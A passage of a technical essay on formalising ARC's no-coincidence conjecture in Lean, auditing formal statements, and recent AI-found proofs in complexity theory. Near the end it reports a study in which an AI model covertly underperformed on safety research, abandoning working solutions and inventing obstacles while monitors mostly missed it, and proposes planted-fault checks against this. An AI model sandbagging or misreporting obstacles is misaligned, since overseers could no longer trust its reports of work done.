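Here `toCNF` translates the circuit into clauses, and `check` checks the solver's proof r line by line. To prove the theorem, we have to show that every hit would satisfy all the clauses, and that if `check` returns true, no assignment satisfies them. Once the theorem is proved, each new circuit only requires running the solver and evaluating `check`.

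Lean can carry out the evaluation in two ways. Its kernel can do it directly, which is slow but requires no additional trust. Lean can also compile `check` and run it as an ordinary program, which is much faster, but the theorem then depends on an extra axiom that in effect states that the compiler works correctly. Lean's built-in `bv_decide` works this way on questions about blocks of bits. The evaluation rules in *Formal Conjectures* forbid this axiom, and Complexitylib does not allow it in its theorems either. For the three-wire example with its nine resolution steps, the kernel is more than fast enough.

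Neither method can handle a well-mixed circuit at n = 20 if the only known proof checks every input. When a circuit has recognisable structure, a specialised verifier is a better choice than a solver. Someone could prove in Lean that the parity verifier never accepts a circuit with a hit, then evaluate the verifier on the circuit and its advice. At n = 20, the evaluation checks eight rows for each of 8,000 gates, or 64,000 rows in total. The same approach works for any verifier that never makes mistakes, but not for the looser verifiers the conjecture needs, because their acceptance does not imply P.

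### What a certificate guarantees

A successful check in Lean guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms. Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, checks proofs by people or AI systems that the reader has no reason to trust. The reader writes the statement in one file with a placeholder, `sorry`, where the proof should be, and the prover supplies a second file with the proof. Comparator then confirms that the second file proves the same statement, that it uses only the permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof. This still assumes that the kernel has no relevant bug, though Comparator can also run an independently written kernel called nanoda. It also assumes that the first file states what the reader meant.

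Anthropic's recent work on Valiant's conjecture illustrates the gap between these two guarantees. In November 2026 the company published a proof of the conjecture, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, found by an internal Claude model and formalised in Lean. The accompanying documentation cautions that "No human mathematician has checked the proof", as NDTV reported. It adds that Lean checks the statements in the formal files, but not whether they capture everything the paper claims. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that the proof has passed three independently written checkers. Using several checkers protects against bugs in any one of them, but not against a mistake in the formal statement, which is the same for all three.

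The gap is smallest when a statement is elementary. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude produced a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. The theorem is about powers of whole numbers, and anyone who knows a little Lean can read its statement in a minute. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes conjectures about integer sequences as relatively safe to formalise because they rarely depend on long chains of definitions. In ARC's conjecture, P and the random circuits are almost this simple to define, but defining the verifier requires a whole model of computation.

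Even careful formalisation leaves mistakes. An audit of 100 statements in *Formal Conjectures* found at least 14 that did not match their source. Four of these could not be proved as written, and three were weaker than intended. Senellart and Gnatenko also found projects that advertised machine-checked results in complexity theory but whose main theorems were empty or relied on unproved assumptions.

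Auditing a statement begins with reading its definitions. Complexitylib keeps them in short files, separate from the proofs, so that a reader can check what a theorem means without following its proof. Small test theorems also help, and the Google DeepMind collection contains 2,144 of them. For ARC's conjecture, it would be useful to prove that the circuit negating every bit has property P for every n ≥ 1 and that the empty circuit never has it.

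Automated provers are good at exposing faults in formal statements. The maintainers of the collection regularly run AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, on both the statements and their negations, then inspect whatever it proves. Most of the mistakes in the table of choices produce a statement that can be settled in a few lines, so if a capable prover quickly appeared to solve the conjecture, it would probably have found one of them.

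A stronger test of the definitions is to prove known relationships. Bailey, who formalized P versus NP and the complexity classes it needs, recommends this in *Complexity Theory in CSLib* (2025). The best candidate is the equivalence between NP = coNP and the version of the conjecture in which V never accepts a circuit without property P. If V had no time limit, or the encoding could contain the answer, that version would be trivially true, and nobody could prove the equivalence without also proving NP = coNP. The test would miss the rounding mistake, because a requirement of zero errors involves no division.

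Finally, two people can formalise the conjecture separately and prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. The machine-based and logic-based definitions of NP differ enough to make this worthwhile. The same could be done for Valiant's conjecture, since OpenAI and Anthropic each published a Lean proof on the same day.

### Adding it to a public library

ARC's conjecture does not appear to be in any public collection of formalised open problems. The largest is Google DeepMind's, with 7,559 Lean statements, of which 1,642 are open research problems. Most come from Paul Erdős's problems, the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences and Wikipedia, and only 122 concern information theory and circuits. Schlesinger's smaller *Open Conjecture Formalizations* includes the Collatz conjecture and several others in number theory.

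The maintainers of Formal Conjectures would probably welcome the conjecture. Bailey (2025), in *Algorithms and Complexity Theory*, asked whether problems about complexity classes belonged in the collection, and a maintainer encouraged him to add them. The collection's instructions ask contributors to link to the source and allow them to define new terms. A contributor could submit the original and weak versions, the test theorems and the provable results above, so that any prover run on the collection would attempt them all.

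A prover may never settle the main statement. *OEIS Open* notes that if a conjecture is independent of Lean's axioms, Lean can prove neither it nor its negation. ARC expects its conjecture to be independent of ZFC if true, and Lean's axioms are somewhat stronger but offer no obvious way to rule out circuits that have P by chance. A better target for a prover would be the claim that one specific verifier is complete, with explicit bounds. If that claim were false, a single circuit would refute it.

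## What AI results in mathematics suggest

AI systems have settled many open problems since late 2025, and several of the results have the same logical form as some part of ARC's conjecture. A result's logical form matters more here than how well known the result is, because a system that can find one surprising polynomial may still be unable to show that every verifier fails. The table sorts the results by what each proof establishes.

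| Result | What the proof establishes | Nearest question about the conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| A five-bit function beats majority (October 2025) | One object exists | Does V miss some circuit? |
| The Jacobian conjecture is false (July 2026) | One object exists | Does V miss some circuit? |
| Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false (May 2026) | Objects of unlimited size exist | Does V fail on a whole family? |
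| The exponential time hypothesis is false (October 2026) | One algorithm works on every input | Is there a verifier that works? |
| The Riemann hypothesis is true (November 2026) | Infinitely many cases contain no exception | Is a given V complete? |
| The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is true (November 2026) | Every object of a certain kind has a simple feature | Does every circuit with P have a reason? |
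| VP ≠ VNP (November 2026) | No small arithmetic circuit works | Does every verifier fail? |

### Single counterexamples

The five-bit function is a counterexample in a problem about guessing from incomplete data. A channel delivers each bit of a random string with probability p and erases it otherwise, and a receiver must guess the value of a function f from the bits that arrive. Researchers had asked whether majority is the easiest balanced function to guess when the number of bits is odd and p is below 1/2. In *Counterexample to majority optimality in NICD with erasures*, Ivanisvili and Xie (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro a public list of open problems. After some numerical experiments, the model proposed a five-bit function that beats majority at p = 0.4.

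One function that does so outputs the common value of the first two bits if they agree, and the majority of the other three if they differ. The receiver's advantage is the probability of a right guess minus the probability of a wrong one. Splitting the calculation by whether neither, one or both of the first two bits arrive, it is

0.36 × 0.212 + 0.48 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.712 = 0.43024.

For majority, the same calculation gives 0.42904. The margin is tiny, but it is enough, and anyone can check it by hand.

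The Jacobian conjecture was far better known and had been open since 1939. It concerns maps whose output coordinates are polynomials in the input coordinates. The determinant of such a map's partial derivatives measures how the map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse, and so it never sends two points to the same place. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Fable found a counterexample in three complex dimensions, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces. With u = 1 + xy, it sends (x, y, z) to

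(u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z).

Differentiating shows that the Jacobian determinant is −2 at every point. Yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0).

People did little here beyond choosing the problem. Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, suggested it, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had the model work on it during the World Cup final. According to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026), others had verified the answer by the time the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning.

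A circuit that defeats one verifier V is also a single counterexample, but it can be much harder to check. Trying every input and every advice string is not feasible at large n, so an AI system would have to supply proofs that its circuit has P and that V cannot accept it. For the case-splitting verifier, both proofs were short because a counting argument covered all the advice strings at once. AI systems are probably already useful for finding flaws in verifiers simple enough to reason about in this way. Finding these flaws would help improve V but would have no bearing on whether the conjecture is true.

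### An infinite family

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that no arrangement has far more such pairs than a suitably scaled grid, where the number grows only slightly faster than n. No single arrangement can refute a claim about growth, so a disproof needs arrangements of more and more points.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had produced a proof resolving one of Erdős's problems, according to MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns for international limits on AI). Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, helped verify the proof, and people rewrote it for clarity. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* suggests that OpenAI tried many of Erdős's problems before solving one. It also reports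 that a mathematician reproduced the result with the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, so the internal model may not have been essential.

A construction of this kind would not refute ARC's conjecture, because the proof that every circuit in the family has P could serve as advice. AI systems have found explicit families that people missed for 80 years, but a counterexample to the conjecture would require circuits that nobody can describe that explicitly.

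### New algorithms

Proving the conjecture would mean finding an algorithm, the verifier, and showing that it works. AI systems have had great success with statements of this form, most strikingly with the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a formula whose clauses have three literals each, and states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables.

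In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a faster algorithm. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, gives the running time of OpenAI's as roughly

exp(n / √log n).

For every constant c > 0, n/√log n is below cn once n is large enough, so the hypothesis is false. The saving is modest at any practical size. Ignoring constants, the exponent shrinks by a factor of about 3.7 for a million variables.

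A faster algorithm also yields shorter certificates. If a formula has no solution, the complete record of the algorithm's run proves it, and a verifier can check the record step by step. But the record is about as long as the running time, which is around e^269,000 steps for a million variables. Even the polynomial n^100 is only about e^1,382 at that size. ARC's verifier can read only advice of polynomial length, so these subexponential certificates are too long for it.

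For ARC's random circuits, the new bound is worse than trying every input. The formula for a circuit at n = 20 has 24,060 variables, which gives an exponent of about 7,600, compared with about 28 for trying all 2^40 relevant inputs. The exponent is so large because the bound depends on all the variables, and most of them describe the inside of the circuit. For the shallow seven-layer circuits, the bound does improve on exhaustive search when n is large, because their hits are the satisfying assignments of a three-literal formula with at most 2n variables.

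Virginia Williams and Josh Alman refuted two older conjectures in the same month. Using a crucial idea from an Anthropic model, they found a way to decide whether three numbers in a list add up to zero, known as the 3SUM problem, in time n^1.9992. Researchers had believed for decades that this takes essentially n² steps. Williams and Alman also reduced the time for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network from n³ to n^2.9995. For a list of a trillion numbers, the 3SUM improvement is about 2%, ignoring constants, but any reduction in the exponent is enough to refute the hardness conjecture. Similarly, a single suitable verifier, however odd, would be enough to prove ARC's conjecture.

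These algorithms are always right, so a proof of correctness can follow their steps. For ARC's conjecture, an AI system might well invent a good V and prove it sound, but proving completeness would still require ruling out circuits that have P by chance alone.

The October result on unique games may be more relevant to De Bona's argument than to ARC's verifier. The unique games conjecture concerns systems of equations of the form xᵢ − xⱼ = b (mod p), for a large enough constant p. It states that even when some assignment satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies 1% is NP-hard. OpenAI's proof translates an NP-hard problem into such equations using a new error-correcting code, and comes with a Lean formalisation. De Bona's extra assumption also requires a translation between problems with a guaranteed statistical property, so it looks like a reasonable target for the same AI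 systems. However, his translation must produce circuits that V often cannot distinguish from random ones, and the unique games conjecture has no similar requirement.

### Statements without exceptions

A single finite calculation could refute the claim that a specific verifier, with explicit limits on advice and time, is complete. The same is true of the Riemann hypothesis, the claim that all of the infinitely many nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line, because a finite calculation could detect any exception. Mathematicians have checked trillions of zeros without finding one.

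On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper, and independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers the next day, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The proof shows that claims of this form are not in general out of AI's reach. It also fits Gowers's principle, since a pattern that held in trillions of cases turned out to have a reason. But this is one example, and mathematicians had expected it. The zeros all belong to one highly structured function, whereas completeness covers every circuit, including any that have property P for no reason.

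The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture comes closer to ARC's idea of a reason. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, states it for polynomials of degree d in n bits, with values between 0 and 1. If such a polynomial's variance does not shrink towards zero, then some bit's influence, which measures how much flipping that bit changes the polynomial's value, is at least 1 divided by a fixed power of d, however large n is. Without the condition on variance, the average of n bits would be a counterexample, because it has degree 1 and variance 1/(4n), and no single bit matters much when n is large.

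We can read the theorem as a small no-coincidence result. A polynomial that varies must have an influential input bit, and naming that bit takes log₂ n bits of advice, or 20 bits when n is a million. A verifier could then estimate the influence by sampling. This resembles the triangle theorem, where the advice was the name of one vertex.

The theorem does not carry over to ARC's circuits because their polynomials have high degree. Each output bit of a three-bit gate is a polynomial of degree at most 3 in the gate's inputs, so after four layers the degree can reach 60, the number of wires at n = 20. At that degree, the theorem adds nothing to the elementary bound that some input bit has influence at least proportional to the variance divided by the number of bits.

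The researcher David Turturean built Physical Superintelligence's (PSI's) system, gave it the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture and checked the results. PSI ran the system on its own infrastructure, according to the company's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). The system found a complete proof, then improved it twice. Root.cz describes the key step as a new combinatorial inequality, which comes from pairing binary inputs using determinants. The proof also draws on earlier work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer, whereas ARC's conjecture lacks comparable groundwork.

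### The nearest relative of a refutation

Refuting ARC's conjecture means ruling out every polynomial-time verifier. The closest AI result is VP ≠ VNP, which rules out every small arithmetic circuit for the permanent. These circuits combine variables and constants by addition and multiplication. VP contains, roughly, the families of polynomials that small circuits can compute, including the determinant. VNP contains sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials, and the permanent is among its hardest members.

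VP ≠ VNP is Valiant's conjecture, for which Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs about six hours apart on 23 November 2026. Anthropic's paper runs to about 70 pages, with some 73,000 lines of Lean, and names Claude as its only author, as kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи* reports. It shows that the permanent of an n-by-n matrix needs circuits of size at least

2^(c(log n)^(4/3))

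for some constant c > 0. With c = 1 and logarithms to base 2, this equals n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3). The exponent grows without limit, so the bound beats every polynomial, but it passes n^10 only when n exceeds 2^1,000. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method takes about 2^n steps, as Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes, so the true cost of the permanent remains wide open.

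The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof has two cases. One uses matrix rank, and the other uses diagonalisation, the old technique of building an object that differs from each candidate on a list in at least one place. He also explains why the result does not separate ordinary complexity classes.

An arithmetic circuit has to compute the permanent as a polynomial, while an ordinary circuit only needs the right values on 0s and 1s. For instance, x and x² are different polynomials but agree on 0 and 1. This extra freedom may make ordinary circuits much more powerful. As another sign of the gap, Fortnow notes that deciding whether an "and" of "or"s is ever true is NP-complete, but a fast randomised test can tell whether an arithmetic circuit in VP computes anything other than the zero polynomial.

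Extending the theorem to ordinary circuits would still not settle whether NP equals coNP. According to Fortnow, the corresponding statement is that small circuits of depth about (log n)² cannot count the solutions of NP problems. Counting solutions may be harder than finding one, so as far as anyone knows, that statement could be true even if P = NP, which would imply NP = coNP.

The two problems also differ in that VP ≠ VNP limits what a circuit can compute unaided, whereas NP ≠ coNP limits what a verifier can check when given the best possible certificate. A lower bound on computation does not rule out short certificates. Even NP ≠ coNP would not be enough to refute the conjecture, because a refutation must also defeat verifiers that make rare mistakes. Another difference is that the permanent is an explicit family, while the circuits in a refutation cannot form an explicit family with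 a proof that its members have P. Diagonalisation might suit this last requirement, since it can treat each verifier separately, but it would have to identify circuits that no fast program can print.

OpenAI made more progress on ordinary circuits on 24 November, when it released a proof that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer. The Russian article *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) gives the lower bound as n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. The Lean version covers only circuits without division.

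One step of the proof uses a lower bound for ordinary Boolean circuits that decide whether a list of n items contains a duplicate. Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed this step while reading the paper. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, they worked out that such circuits need at least n(log n)^a gates for some constant a > 0. OpenAI had not presented this bound as a result, and the Lean check does not fully cover it. Earlier bounds for comparable problems had remained at a constant times n since the early 1970s. A separate paper on the duplicate problem followed on 4 December.

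This bound applies to unrestricted circuits, where arithmetic lower bounds stop being useful. It is also far weaker than a refutation requires. If a were 1, the bound for a list of a billion items would be about 30 times larger than one proportional to n, whereas a refutation needs a lower bound that exceeds every polynomial and holds even with advice.

### What complexity theorists now expect

Refuting the conjecture would prove NP ≠ coNP and therefore P ≠ NP, so it cannot happen before P ≠ NP is proved. Experts disagree sharply about how near such a proof is.

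Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP has changed little. It was 97%, dropped to 95% when the exponential time hypothesis was refuted, and rose to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. His view of when a proof might come changed much more. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), written the day after the matrix result, he feels for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". The lower bound changed his view because he had never expected a proof that matrix multiplication needs noticeably more than n² operations to be much easier than a proof of P ≠ NP.

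AI results in mathematics have not changed Fortnow's view of P versus NP. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), he writes that he believes P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, from people or machines. A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and he sees no good way to do this. He compares using language models on the problem to setting many cavemen to work on reaching the moon.

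One reader replied that people could once have said the same of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, which also required ruling out every possible arrangement, and which mathematicians eventually proved with methods that did not exist when Kepler posed it. This is a good answer to the argument from infinitely many cases, which VP ≠ VNP also overcame, but a weaker one to Fortnow's other point, that no known technique handles unrestricted computation. РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks the new results may bring researchers closer to P versus NP, but that settling it will probably take new approaches.

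Forecasts in this field have a poor record, with some too optimistic and others too pessimistic. In 2006, Bill Gasarch thought someone would prove the unique games conjecture by 2011. In January 2026, he expected a proof to take another 10 to 20 years, as he recalls in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Gasarch, 2026), but OpenAI released one that October.

Even if Aaronson is right, ARC's conjecture could remain unrefuted, because P ≠ NP is only one of several things a refutation would have to establish.

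### What a failed search is worth

Aaronson reports that OpenAI's release on 6 October contained 372 results from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of about 9%, with an average of around three hours of computing per problem. P ≠ NP was not among the results, though he assumes OpenAI tried it. The roughly 3,600 failed attempts are almost no evidence of whether the statements were true, false or just too hard to settle in three hours.

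A travelling-salesman problem shows how much work it can take to prove that no better solution exists. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden, 855,597 units long on a mathematical map. Anyone could check its length. Proving that no shorter tour existed took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*. The same difficulty applies to circuits that defeat V. An AI system that finds such a circuit can supply proofs with it, but if the system reports that it searched hard and found none, readers have to trust its account of the search.

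That trust is not always justified. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when framed as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

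Hidden slacking could make a failed search seem like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some circuit defeats V, and that an honest search would find such a circuit 80% of the time if one exists. If that search fails, the chance that one exists drops from 50% to 17%. If slacking cuts the search's success rate to 10/16 of its honest level, or 50%, a failed search lowers the chance only to 33%, but the reader sees the same report in both cases.

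A similar drop seems less likely here, because OpenAI linked it to the model's ethical doubts about tasks such as teaching models to evade monitors, and a search for reversible circuits is unlikely to raise any. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. The task also doesn't have to mention AI safety, because the conjecture is a statement of pure complexity theory. An experimenter could run the same search with and without the AI safety description and compare the results. A better check would be to mix in verifiers with known faults, such as the one limited to n⁶ cases, and see how often the system finds the circuits that defeat them. Its success rate on these would give a rough idea of how much evidence its failures provide about other verifiers, though an unknown fault may be much harder to find than a planted one.

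### Choosing the right statement

In the results above, the AI systems mostly worked on problems that people had already stated precisely. Mathew suggested the Jacobian conjecture, and Turturean had the system work on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The statement of ARC's question has been less stable. ARC abandoned two earlier definitions, and the published versions for circuits and for neural networks both need repairs because P is sometimes too common.

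Current systems could probably catch faults like these, since each one can be found by estimating a probability. Choosing a replacement definition is more open-ended, because it has to be natural, difficult and informative about neural networks, and no automatic test can score that combination. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are a small sample, and both were about AI, not complexity theory, but the agents failed at the stage where ARC would most need help. Zamir and Williams's discovery is consistent with this, because it took two people to notice that a step in a paper about matrices answered a 50-year-old question.

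ARC also needs to understand any proof it gets, because it wants explanations it can use in algorithms. That can take a lot of work, as it did with the unique games proof. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, found OpenAI's paper impossible to read without AI help and called its new code "alien craziness". She spent several weeks on it with GPT-6 Astra and with experts including Subhash Khot, who posed the conjecture, and by the end of October she could explain it in two-hour talks. A proof of ARC's conjecture might take similar work to understand.
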